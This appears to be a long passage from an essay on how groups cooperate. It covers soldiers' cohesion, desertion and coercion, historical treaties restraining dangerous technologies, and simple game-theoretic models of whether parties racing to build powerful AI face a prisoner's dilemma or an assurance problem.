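Costa and Kahn conclude that the make-up of the company mattered more than ideology or morale. The table exaggerates the difference, however, because nobody could have recruited such uniform companies. A company whose members were all the same age would be about nine standard deviations from the average. For a more realistic difference of one standard deviation, their estimates imply a desertion rate about 25 per cent higher in companies with more mixed occupations, 11 per cent higher for age and 7 per cent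 higher for birthplace. The birthplace effect could easily be due to chance. Whatever led men to enlist early and willingly also mattered. Volunteers deserted at a rate 25 per cent lower than draftees and paid substitutes, and men who joined in 1863 deserted at more than twice the rate of those who joined in 1861.

Companies of similar men may also have held together for reasons other than affection. A farmer who deserted a company of his neighbours could hardly go home, but a deserter could disappear into a large city, and men who enlisted in large cities did desert more often. Similarity did not always reduce desertion. Artisans deserted less when they served with many other artisans, but labourers deserted more when they served with many other labourers. Costa and Kahn also cite the sociologist Peter Bearman, who found that Confederate companies from North Carolina had higher desertion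 rates when their members came from the same place, which suggests that loyalty to neighbours can also lead men to go home together.

### Liking comrades and wanting to succeed

Cohesion can mean social cohesion, which is how much the members of a group like each other and enjoy each other's company, or task cohesion, which is their shared commitment to a goal that needs all of them. A tank crew can work superbly together without wanting to socialize, and close friends can agree to avoid a dangerous patrol.

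Robert MacCoun, Elizabeth Kier and Aaron Belkin (2006) argued that task cohesion, or shared commitment to the group's task, predicts performance. They relied partly on a 1994 review in which Brian Mullen and Carolyn Copper combined the results of 49 studies. More cohesive groups did somewhat better on average, but commitment to the task accounted for most of the connection. Success also seemed to increase cohesion more than the reverse, so a victorious platoon may be close because it won.

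A later review by Daniel Beal and colleagues (2003) found that liking had its own link with performance, so friendship can't be dismissed. The evidence favours task cohesion as the more dependable predictor, but many of the groups in these reviews were sports teams or students, and few were in combat, where people have reason to flee.

The distinction also explains why Shils and Janowitz's theory is incomplete. Wanting his comrades' respect keeps a soldier in the line only if they respect soldiers who stay, so something besides that desire must lead them to judge each other by whether they fight.

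### Belief in the cause

The historian Omer Bartov argued that Nazi ideology played this part, and that small groups on the Eastern Front did not last long enough to explain the army's endurance. Fritz cites a soldier who wrote in July 1941 that his division had fallen to less than half its strength and had lost 80 per cent of its officers. A corporal in another division reported that three-quarters of his company were casualties, and by late October only 20 men remained. If soldiers had fought only for old friends, such units should have collapsed.

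Bartov pointed instead to years of indoctrination in schools, the Hitler Youth and the army. Fritz agrees that ideas mattered but thinks Bartov focused too much on racism and hatred. Many soldiers' letters also express faith in a united national community that had overcome the humiliation of the First World War. Army censors read some of these letters, and criticising the government could lead to a death sentence. But between 40 and 50 billion letters passed through the German military post, far too many to check, and nobody forced soldiers to praise Hitler to their families.

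The losses prove that long friendships were not essential, but not that ideology replaced them. Soldiers can form close ties with strangers within days, particularly if they have grown up admiring comradeship. Ideology and loyalty are also hard to separate, because a soldier could have learned from the Nazis what a good comrade was. *Psychology of "comradeship" in Hitler's armies* (2023) describes the historian Thomas Kühne's objection that the small-group theory makes the typical German soldier seem free of Nazi or racist beliefs.

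A soldier who desperately wants Germany to win may still leave the fighting to others. His beliefs will keep him in the line only if he thinks leaving would be wrong, whatever its effect on the result. A sense of duty or honour works in this way.

The importance of belief seems to depend on how an army recruits. Costa and Kahn cite a survey of Americans who had volunteered for the Spanish Civil War, who said ideology helped them overcome fear more than anything else did. American soldiers in the Second World War gave it only a small role. The volunteers had crossed an ocean to fight for a foreign government, so they were bound to include an unusual number of believers.

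### Execution and blocking units

Fear can keep soldiers from running even if they have neither friends in the ranks nor convictions. In the cavalry example, the army would have to shoot about 12 per cent of the runners who survived the battle to make running as dangerous as standing. A general could also make running more dangerous without executing anyone, by destroying the bridge behind the line.

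The Union Army rarely executed deserters. Costa and Kahn report that about 200,000 men deserted, and that the army caught 80,000 of them and executed 147, fewer than one deserter in a thousand. Guards behind the lines were reluctant to shoot men who wore the same uniform. An army that relies on punishment therefore also has to motivate the people who carry it out.

British courts in the First World War sentenced more than 3,000 soldiers to death, and the army executed about one in eight of them. Daniel Chen (2017) found that the choice of whom to spare was close to random, so he could compare units where the army had shot a man with units where it had spared him. He found only limited evidence that executing deserters deterred others from leaving. After the army executed an Irish soldier, absences increased, particularly among the Irish. Soldiers who think a punishment is unjust may become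 less willing to serve.

Germany and the Soviet Union used far more force against their own soldiers in the Second World War. German military courts had at least 15,000 soldiers executed, compared with 48 in the First World War, so fear, rather than comradeship or ideology, could explain why German soldiers kept fighting. In August 1941, Stalin's Order 270 classed surrender as desertion and allowed the authorities to arrest the families of those who surrendered. Order 227, issued in July 1942, sent men accused of indiscipline to penal units in the most dangerous sectors and required blocking units to detain or execute soldiers who retreated.

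Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov (2022), in *Fighting for Tyranny*, asked whether soldiers who had seen Stalin's terror before the war fought differently. They linked the records of more than 11 million Red Army soldiers to police files and counted the political arrests within 10 kilometres of each man's birthplace. They compared men born in the same square of countryside, 25 kilometres across, where differences in the number of arrests seem to have depended largely on chance. They also compared men born on opposite sides of regional borders, because a zealous police chief could mean many more arrests on one side than on the other. The table shows the estimated effect of 32 arrests near a soldier's birthplace, compared with none.

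| Outcome | Average for all soldiers | Effect within the same square | Effect near regional borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed or wounded | 21.4% | +1.8 points | +6.3 points |
| Missing, captured, deserted or punished | 25.6% | −0.4 points | −1.8 points |
| Won a medal for bravery | 17.9% | −0.7 points | −3.1 points |

Men from heavily repressed places were clearly more likely to die fighting and less likely to do anything exceptional. They were also less likely to flee, but that effect is only marginally significant in both comparisons.

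Rozenas and colleagues explain this with a model in which repression has two effects. It makes a soldier less willing to fight for the state, and it also makes him more afraid of falling short of his orders. He chooses an effort, a, that minimises

(a − (ω − αr))² + δr(a − A)²,

where ω is his willingness to fight without repression, r is the repression he has seen, α is how much it alienates him, δ is how much it frightens him, and A is the effort his officers order. The second term applies only if a is below A. Suppose A is 10 and the other three values, r, α and δ, are all 1. A reluctant soldier with ω = 4 would have made an effort of 4, but repression raises it to 6.5. An eager soldier with ω = 13 would have made an effort of 13, and repression lowers it to 12. The army gets more obedience and less initiative.

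Rozenas and colleagues can't rule out the alternative explanation that commanders sent soldiers from suspect places to die and denied them medals. But the pattern also appears among soldiers serving in the same units at the same time, and the researchers found no sign that the army passed over men from suspect places for promotion or assigned them to units under heavier fire.

Coercion during the war had similar effects. *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War* (Lyall and Zhukov 2025) tracked 1,048 Soviet divisions month by month and counted the secret-police officers in each who had the power to punish deserters. Doubling their number was associated with about two fewer missing soldiers and about three more deaths a month in an average division, and with fewer medals for bravery. The police sent more officers to units where they expected soldiers to flee. This should make coercion look less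 effective than it was, so the reduction in flight is probably real.

Two otherwise similar divisions fought side by side near Leningrad in autumn 1941. The 168th had 57 such police officers and the 90th had one. The 168th's blocking units stopped fleeing soldiers on the roads and sent them back, and its general ordered repeated frontal attacks, some without artillery. The 90th fell apart during the retreat, and soldiers slipped away at night or changed into civilian clothes. In October, dead soldiers made up 34 per cent of the 168th's recorded losses and 19 per cent of the 90th's, while prisoners made up 4 per cent of the 168th's and 20 per cent of the 90th's. Comparing one pair of divisions can't separate the effect of the police from that of an aggressive general, but it illustrates how coercion can keep a unit together and kill more of its members.

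Lyall and Zhukov (2023) cite an estimate that nearly a third of all armies have used some kind of blocking unit in conventional wars since 1800. In data on 526 battles between 1939 and 2011, armies with blocking units again had fewer soldiers go missing but more killed. They also lost more soldiers relative to the enemy's losses. Their countries won 28 per cent of their wars and lost 42 per cent, while other countries won 37 per cent and lost 30 per cent. The Soviet Union was one of the countries that used blocking units and won. Desperate governments are more likely to threaten their own soldiers, so blocking units may be a symptom of defeat as much as a cause.

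### How flight and surrender spread

Even a soldier who would never be the first to run has reason to follow others. In the version of the cavalry example where each missing man lowers the line's chance of holding by 40 percentage points, standing is safer only for a man who thinks the line has at least a 78 per cent chance of holding with him in it. If he sees a few men leave and his confidence drops to 70 per cent, leaving becomes safer for him too, and his departure will lower the next man's confidence. Soviet commanders at Leningrad feared this kind of cascade during retreats, when soldiers could no longer see their officers.

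Todd Lehmann and Yuri Zhukov (2019) argued that surrender can also spread from one battle to another. A soldier deciding whether to fight has to guess what his comrades will do, and his best clue is what soldiers in a similar position did recently. In battles from interstate wars between 1939 and 2011, they found that mass surrender was more likely after earlier surrenders and unlikely without a recent precedent. Bad leadership, hunger and a hopeless war can also cause repeated surrenders, so imitation isn't the only cause of the pattern. But the theory explains why armies try so hard to suppress news of surrenders, and why an army can fight for years and then collapse within weeks.

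Soldiers are likely to have less confidence in one another if their state treats some of them as enemies. In *Divided Armies* (2020), Jason Lyall measured this inequality in armies from 1800 to 2011. Each ethnic group in an army scores 0 if the state treats it as a full part of the nation, 0.5 if the state discriminates against it and 1 if the state represses it. Lyall multiplied each group's score by its share of the army and added the results. An army with 60 per cent full citizens, 30 per cent who face discrimination and 10 per cent who face repression scores 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25.

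More unequal armies suffered more desertion and defection and did worse in battle. Soldiers from mistreated groups had less reason to fight and could more easily persuade one another to leave. Commanders who expected this kept these soldiers under guard or used simple tactics that gave them few chances to escape but led to more deaths. *What Are We Fighting for?* (2014) describes an example from 1941, when Red Army soldiers from regions the Soviet Union had annexed in the previous two years left their posts and went home.

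This is compatible with the finding that repression made Soviet soldiers less likely to flee. Rozenas and colleagues compared men from neighbouring places and allowed for ethnicity, while Lyall compared whole armies. Fear can make one man more obedient than his neighbour even if an army full of frightened and resentful men performs badly. Lyall's work also suggests a different reading of the Union companies. Mixed units may fail because of how the state and the soldiers treat the groups in them, rather than because diversity itself makes cooperation impossible.

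### When soldiers cooperate against their commanders

Soldiers who trust each other can use that trust to avoid fighting. On the Western Front in the First World War, opposing units in quiet sectors often reached unspoken truces. They left each other alone at mealtimes. Gunners shelled the same empty spot at the same hour each day so that the enemy could stay clear and headquarters would still get reports of regular firing. The sociologist Tony Ashworth (1980) estimated from soldiers' diaries, letters and memoirs that such truces occurred in about a third of British divisions' tours in the trenches.

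In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod explained the informal truces between opposing trench units in the First World War as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The same small units faced each other for weeks, so each could retaliate later for an attack, and some inflicted two or three casualties for each one they suffered. Snipers showed their accuracy by repeatedly hitting the same spot on a wall. When one unit relieved another, the departing soldiers told the newcomers about the arrangement. These truces were unwritten, and any officer who openly agreed to one risked a court martial.

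The statistician Andrew Gelman disputed whether this was a prisoner's dilemma. A soldier who fired drew fire in return and gained little personally from killing one of the enemy, so he may have preferred a quiet day whatever the other side did. This argument is persuasive for an ordinary rifleman, but retaliation still mattered. Some soldiers wanted revenge and some officers wanted results, and the threat of return fire gave their comrades a reason to restrain them.

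British commanders weakened the truces by ordering frequent raids on enemy trenches. Soldiers could fire harmlessly into the air, but headquarters could check whether a raid had taken place, since a successful one brought back prisoners and a failed one usually left casualties. Raids also gave the other side something to avenge, which made the next truce harder to establish.

The French mutinies of 1917 were a more open refusal. In April General Robert Nivelle launched an offensive he had promised would break through the German lines within 48 hours. It failed with enormous losses, and over the following weeks soldiers in about half of France's infantry divisions disobeyed in some way. Most of the trouble began in rest areas, where men could talk before returning to the front. They usually refused as a group, which protected them as a simultaneous walkout protects strikers. Many said they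 would defend their trenches but not join another hopeless attack.

Courts martial convicted about 3,400 men and passed more than 500 death sentences, but the army carried out only about 50. Philippe Pétain, who replaced Nivelle in May, suspended large offensives, gave soldiers more leave and improved their food. The executions and the concessions came together, so it is impossible to say exactly how much each did to end the mutinies. But the mutinies affected half the army's divisions, too many to bring back under control by shooting soldiers, and the concessions met most of the mutineers' immediate demands.

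### Desertion in Ukraine and Russia

The war in Ukraine shows how large desertion can become without causing an army to collapse. Ukrainian prosecutors opened about 290,000 cases of desertion or absence without leave between January 2022 and September 2025. In January 2026, when the army had roughly 900,000 members, the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent. Only some of these soldiers had fled permanently. Others left one brigade to join another with a better commander, and about 30,000 absentees returned in the nine months after the law changed to let first-time offenders come back without punishment.

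The Russian figures are lower but less reliable. In September 2025 Mariana Katzarova, the UN expert on human rights in Russia, reported that at least 50,000 soldiers had deserted since the invasion began. By the middle of that year, the independent Russian news site Mediazona had counted more than 20,000 court cases for refusing to serve. Commanders can send a man straight back to the front without a trial, in which case he does not appear in the court figures.

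The difference doesn't show that Russian methods work better. Lyall and Zhukov cite reports that Russian forces have held men in open pits and threatened to shoot those who retreated, which should reduce desertion. But Russia has also paid recruits very large bonuses, while many Ukrainian soldiers have served for years with no fixed date for going home. Ukraine's figures count people the state has recorded as absent, while Russia's are partly outside estimates. Both armies were still fighting after losing tens of thousands of soldiers to desertion, so desertion on this scale doesn't necessarily start a cascade. Most absentees seem to have left one or a few at a time, often from hospitals, training grounds or leave, where their departure did not open a gap in front of their comrades.

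### How decentralised an army is

Armies are weak evidence that groups can cooperate without authority. The state decides who serves, puts strangers into groups, teaches them what they owe each other and punishes those who leave. Even the Union Army, which rarely executed anyone, could imprison deserters or stop their pay. Most of its soldiers had also chosen to enlist.

But authority can't explain everything soldiers do under fire. An officer often can't see every soldier, and anyone who shoots deserters must obey orders too. The trench truces are the clearest case of decentralised coordination here, because soldiers on both sides kept them up without a common authority and against their own commanders' orders. These soldiers were in small groups that faced the same opponents every day and could quickly tell when someone had broken the truce. Larger operations needed commanders, but the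 commanders also needed their soldiers' consent. Pétain could order the French regiments back into the line in 1917, but he had to give up the attacks they had refused to make.

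## Agreements to hold back dangerous technologies

The ozone treaty, open-source software, strikes and armies are well known because people cooperated. Anyone who studies only such cases will overestimate how often cooperation works, an error called selection bias. The four cases also did not require rivals to give up a decisive advantage. CFCs were a minor product even for DuPont, and soldiers cooperate with each other to beat somebody else. Agreeing to give up a powerful new weapon is harder, because a country that does so may lose the next war to one that secretly keeps it.

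### What a fairer sample would contain

Selection bias can also mislead people about why cooperation works. Suppose governments tried to restrain 40 technologies, with these results.

| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| With inspections | 8 | 24 |
| Without inspections | 2 | 6 |

The attempts succeeded a quarter of the time, with or without inspections. Someone who looked only at the successes, 80 per cent of which had inspections, would recommend inspections to everyone without seeing that 80 per cent of the failures had them too.

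A fairer sample would start with every technology that people at the time thought dangerous, whatever happened next. It would include the 1899 Hague declaration against shells that spread poison gas, which did not prevent gas warfare in 1915, and the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body, which the Soviet Union rejected. It would also include technologies that alarmed people but that no government tried to negotiate about.

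Nobody has compiled such a list, and it would be hard to do well. Cheats hide their violations, which makes restraint look more common than it was, while a weapon that nobody built leaves few documents for historians. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, relays similar warnings from other scholars about biased records and about reasoning from a single case. A few cases involving real rivals can show how restraint works or fails, but not how often it does either.

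### Battleships and missile defences

Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy largely stopped building battleships for ten years and scrapped dozens of large warships, built or under construction. They capped the total tonnage of their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. The United States had the most to give up, since it could afford to outbuild everyone, although Congress was reluctant to pay for it. The other countries also wanted to spend less. Japan's navy was taking about a third of the government's budget.

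The treaty had no inspectors. Governments told one another when they started a ship and how big it would be. Battleships took years to build, so foreign naval attachés had plenty of time to notice one in a shipyard. If all the parties build equally fast and respond as soon as they notice cheating, a cheat's lead lasts only as long as the others take to notice, and a six-month lead in battleships would not have mattered much.

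Smaller breaches were easier to hide. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so governments competed by building cruisers, and some exceeded the size limit. In 1936 an Italian cruiser docked at Gibraltar for repairs, and the British discovered that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit. By then Japan, which resented its lower ratio, had given notice that it would leave, and the limits ended that December. Japan went on to build the two heaviest battleships in history, hiding the work behind screens. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, counts the treaty as a relative success and notes that it set numerical limits on ships nobody had yet designed. It held for about 14 years but did not survive Japan's decision to expand by force.

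The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty more directly answers the objection about decisive advantages. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to leave almost all of its territory undefended against the other's nuclear missiles. A defence that worked would have let its owner attack without fearing retaliation, and even an imperfect one would have led the other side to build more missiles. Each side checked the other by satellite. In 1983 the Americans spotted a large radar at a Siberian site where the treaty did not allow one, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation.

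The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build defences against smaller enemies. Sceptics can fairly say that each side gave up less than it seems, because neither knew how to build a defence that would stop a large attack.

### The end of New START

Other treaties limited the missiles and warheads themselves. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 today. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits the American and Russian reductions since the Cold War to a series of agreements between the two countries, though the end of the Cold War also removed much of the reason for having so many warheads. The last of these agreements, New START, took effect in 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and let each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year.

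Verification stopped while the treaty's limits were still in force. The two governments suspended inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending data about its forces, and the United States did the same in return, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. By January 2025 the US State Department could say only that Russia might have gone slightly over the limit for part of the previous year.

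New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its main limits for another year if the United States did too. The Moscow Times (2026) reported that President Donald Trump said this sounded "like a good idea" but never formally replied. On the day the treaty ended, Trump called for a better one. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) says that his administration wanted China to take part in the talks. The New Arab's *New START treaty expires, removing constraints on Russia and US nuclear arms* (2026) explains that China refuses because it has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia.

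*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal between the US and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. Almost eight months later, the Kremlin was complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, but a statement of that kind sets no limits.

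The United States and Russia may build more weapons, but neither has to. Many of their missiles carry fewer warheads than they could, so either country could add hundreds fairly quickly, and without inspections the other would struggle to count them. Including China would make it harder to set limits. If the United States wanted as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wanted as many as the United States, no set of numbers would satisfy both unless China had none.

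### Nuclear inspections and the secret Soviet germ weapons

A nuclear weapons programme is easier to hide than a battleship, but it requires uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to make them. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a vague promise of disarmament from the five countries that already had the bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) audits the members' nuclear material, seals containers and puts cameras in storerooms. It aims to notice within a month if 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, about enough for one bomb, goes missing. Finke points out that governments had never before accepted so much control by an international body.

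In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Three of the nine, India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq stayed in the treaty but violated it, partly in buildings next to those that inspectors visited. The International Atomic Energy Agency learned how much it had missed only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors have since gained wider powers, but only in countries that agree to them.

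Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up little by joining, because they had neither the means nor a strong reason to build a bomb. South Korea and Taiwan had both in the 1970s, but the United States, which protected them, pressed them to stop their weapons programs. The five nuclear powers kept their own weapons. The treaty is therefore better evidence that rivals can work together to restrain other countries than that they will restrain themselves.

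The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons for all its members but has no inspectors. The United States had already given up its own programme in 1969. It had nuclear weapons to deter attacks, and cheap germ weapons would mostly have helped poorer enemies.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded around 1973 that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Western governments began to understand the scale of the programme only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.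 President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

Veterans of the programme later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have reassured them, but would have been difficult because the same equipment can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that it would expose commercial and military secrets without catching cheats. The United States and Russia still accuse each other of breaking the convention.

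The Soviet programme stayed largely hidden for about 16 years, roughly three times as long as the illegal production of CFC-11, which scientists could detect in the air. How long a violation stays hidden seems to depend more on whether it leaves evidence that others can see, weigh or sample than on how much the treaty matters.

### Scientists who paused their own work

In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The group worried that the experiments might create bacteria that made new toxins, resisted antibiotics or carried genes from tumour viruses. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

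No one seems to have broken the pause, although nobody policed it. Few laboratories could do the work, the scientists knew each other, and many of them depended on the same public funders. The pause also required little sacrifice. It lasted about seven months and covered only certain experiments, so nobody had to give up a discovery for good.

The rules that followed came under more strain. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing other groups to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the US National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and started again. American officials began relaxing the rules the following year, as experience suggested the original fears had been exaggerated.

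The bar on heritable human gene editing, which changes embryos in ways that later generations inherit, has lasted longer, even without a worldwide treaty. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had used forged documents to get past ethical review. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Several prominent researchers called for a global moratorium in 2019, but governments did not agree on one and mostly relied on national law. Françoise Baylis and colleagues reported in 2020 that 75 countries prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, a few with exceptions, and they found no country that expressly allowed such pregnancies.

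Parents have had little reason to test these laws, since most couples who carry a genetic disease can already avoid passing it on by screening embryos. That may change as editing becomes safer and can do more. In 2025 several American start-ups announced plans to develop embryo editing. If they succeed, it should become clearer how much of the restraint came from law and stigma, and how much from lack of demand.

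### Technologies that stalled without an agreement

Countries sometimes hold back from a technology without any agreement, because it is unattractive, too expensive or frightening to the public. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists technologies that seem to have substantial economic value but that people have slowed for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning and recreational drugs. The list also includes vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

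Grace uses the list to argue that slowing AI would be less radical than many people think. Grace also argues that coordination often needs no negotiation. For example, the whole world avoids eating sand because hardly anyone wants to, and stigma deters people from doing some other things.

Most of these technologies may have offered too little to be a real test. Grace partly concedes this for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, adding that "maybe these just aren't useful". Human cloning would also do little for most people or governments. Nuclear power and a strep A vaccine, however, could have brought large benefits. But most of the people who die of strep A live in poorer countries. They had no say in the American rules, and a vaccine maker could expect little profit from them. Their case shows that a valuable technology can stall when the people able to develop it would get little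 of the value. It is weaker evidence that a technology can stall when its developers expect to become rich or win wars.

Governments also slowed some of these technologies only in certain places. France banned fracking in 2011 while American production soared. Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023 while China built dozens. Local restraint makes sense if people are worried about their own groundwater or a reactor near their own city. If a technology endangers everyone, safety becomes a weakest-link good, meaning that everyone's risk depends on the least cautious country. Human cloning and heritable gene editing are more relevant examples because almost nobody has pursued them anywhere, but their benefits have also been among the smallest of these technologies.

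### Secrecy among physicists

In 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilárd tried to keep nuclear weapons from Nazi Germany by persuading other physicists not to publish their work on chain reactions. The plan failed because one group, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris, refused and published its results that April, which left the others little reason to stay silent.

American scientists began to withhold papers more systematically in 1940, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. Soviet spies also got into the American bomb project. Toby Ord, whose study Hatz reviews, concludes from this that even very tight security would not keep rivals far behind. In an earlier study, Grace judged that Szilárd's efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best.

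Secrecy can also hinder an agreement. A government that hides its work from rivals has trouble showing them that it has stopped, and the Soviet germ programme suggests that rivals may assume it has not.

### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Governments have discussed limits on them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. A review conference in 2021 ended without binding rules (Klare 2022, *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*).

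The next UN arms conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such an agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough.

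*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an article in a publication run by an advocacy group, describes the last night of the talks. At about two in the morning, the draft would have committed delegates to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting the instrument before the members decide whether it should be legally binding.

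Campaigners called the result a delay, while the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called it a significant step forward. The result commits governments to produce a text, which the 2021 conference did not. But the members decide by consensus, so any one of them can still block binding rules in 2028. Even if each of 128 governments independently had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing, they would all agree only about 28 per cent of the time. In practice, the objections come from the countries with the most advanced weapons, whose restraint would matter most.

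The Montreal Protocol could take effect without every country's consent. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could also negotiate outside the consensus system, as governments did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. More than 160 countries joined that ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* quotes the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, who called the choice over limits on military AI a "prisoner's dilemma". The landmine withdrawals fit that description, since these countries did not want to fight without a weapon their enemy would use.

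### The nuclear analogy in AI debates

Many proposals for governing AI draw on nuclear history. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that the most powerful AI systems might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hatz reviewed 43 works on possible lessons for AI from the nuclear case.

Supporters of comparing AI to nuclear technology point out that both can do great good or harm on a global scale, and that great powers compete over both. Controls on advanced chips might work like controls on uranium, because few companies can make the chips and inspectors can count them. Governments will also sometimes consider drastic ideas. Between 1944 and 1951, officials seriously discussed handing dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

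Critics reply that a nuclear bomb is one kind of weapon, while AI has uses across the economy. Private companies lead its development, and the technology changes quickly. Anyone who steals a trained AI model can copy it, which is impossible with uranium, and chips don't give off radiation that might help inspectors find them. The bombing of Hiroshima also left little doubt about what nuclear weapons could do, whereas experts and governments still disagree about the dangers of AI.

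Hatz argues that such differences don't make the comparison useless, because it is worth knowing that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is true, but the analogy becomes almost impossible to refute if every similarity counts as a lesson in what to copy and every difference as a lesson in what to avoid. A stricter test would be whether nuclear weapons are a better guide than some other technology. Germ weapons may be a closer match for inspections of what software can do, because in both cases harmless and dangerous work can look much the same from outside. Hatz's sample also has a selection problem, because it includes only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and most of these were bound to come from people who find the comparison helpful.

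In their review, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it would have preserved America's lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also fits this explanation.

The Washington Naval Treaty suggests that mutual fear of destruction isn't always necessary for countries to agree to limit their weapons, and that a country may even accept a weaker position if it gets enough in return. Japan agreed to a smaller battleship fleet than the United States or Britain. In exchange, it saved a great deal of money, and the other two promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

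## Whether limiting dangerous AI is a free-rider problem, a race or an assurance problem

The naval and missile treaties held as long as their main members thought they were better off in them. Whether governments and companies could similarly restrain AI depends on what they expect to happen if they build the most powerful systems they can. If they expect to win and survive, each will be tempted to build while the others hold back. If they think they may well destroy themselves too, they may be glad to stop if the others do.

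### How the danger changes the game

Grace's 2022 essay on slowing AI compares simple games between two parties who each decide whether to build a powerful AI system. Building costs 1. A party that builds alone takes everything the other has, worth 10, and if both build, neither gains on the other. But if anyone builds, there is also a chance, p, of a catastrophe that costs each party 10. Grace gives the payoffs for a chance of 50 per cent, and the same reasoning gives them for any p. One party gets

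- 0 if both hold back;
- 9 − 20p if it builds alone;
- −10 if only the other builds, since it loses everything with or without a catastrophe;
- −1 − 10p if both build.

| One party's payoff | 10% chance of catastrophe | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, the other holds back | 7 | −1 | −10 |
| It holds back, the other builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −2 | −6 | −10.5 |

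At 10 per cent, the parties face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by building whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither built. At 50 per cent, they face an assurance problem, in which each party should do what it expects the other to do. A party that builds alone loses 1, but if the other party builds, building too gives it −6 instead of −10. At 95 per cent, each party does better by holding back whatever the other does, so they don't need an agreement. The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance problem at 45 per cent, where the payoff from building alone, 9 − 20p, is zero, and the assurance problem ends at 90 per cent.

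An assurance problem can still be hard to solve. With these payoffs, a party should hold back only if the probability that the other will hold back is at least 0.9/p − 1, where p is the chance of catastrophe. If p is 50 per cent, a party should still build unless it is at least 80 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. If p is 75 per cent, it needs to be only 20 per cent sure.

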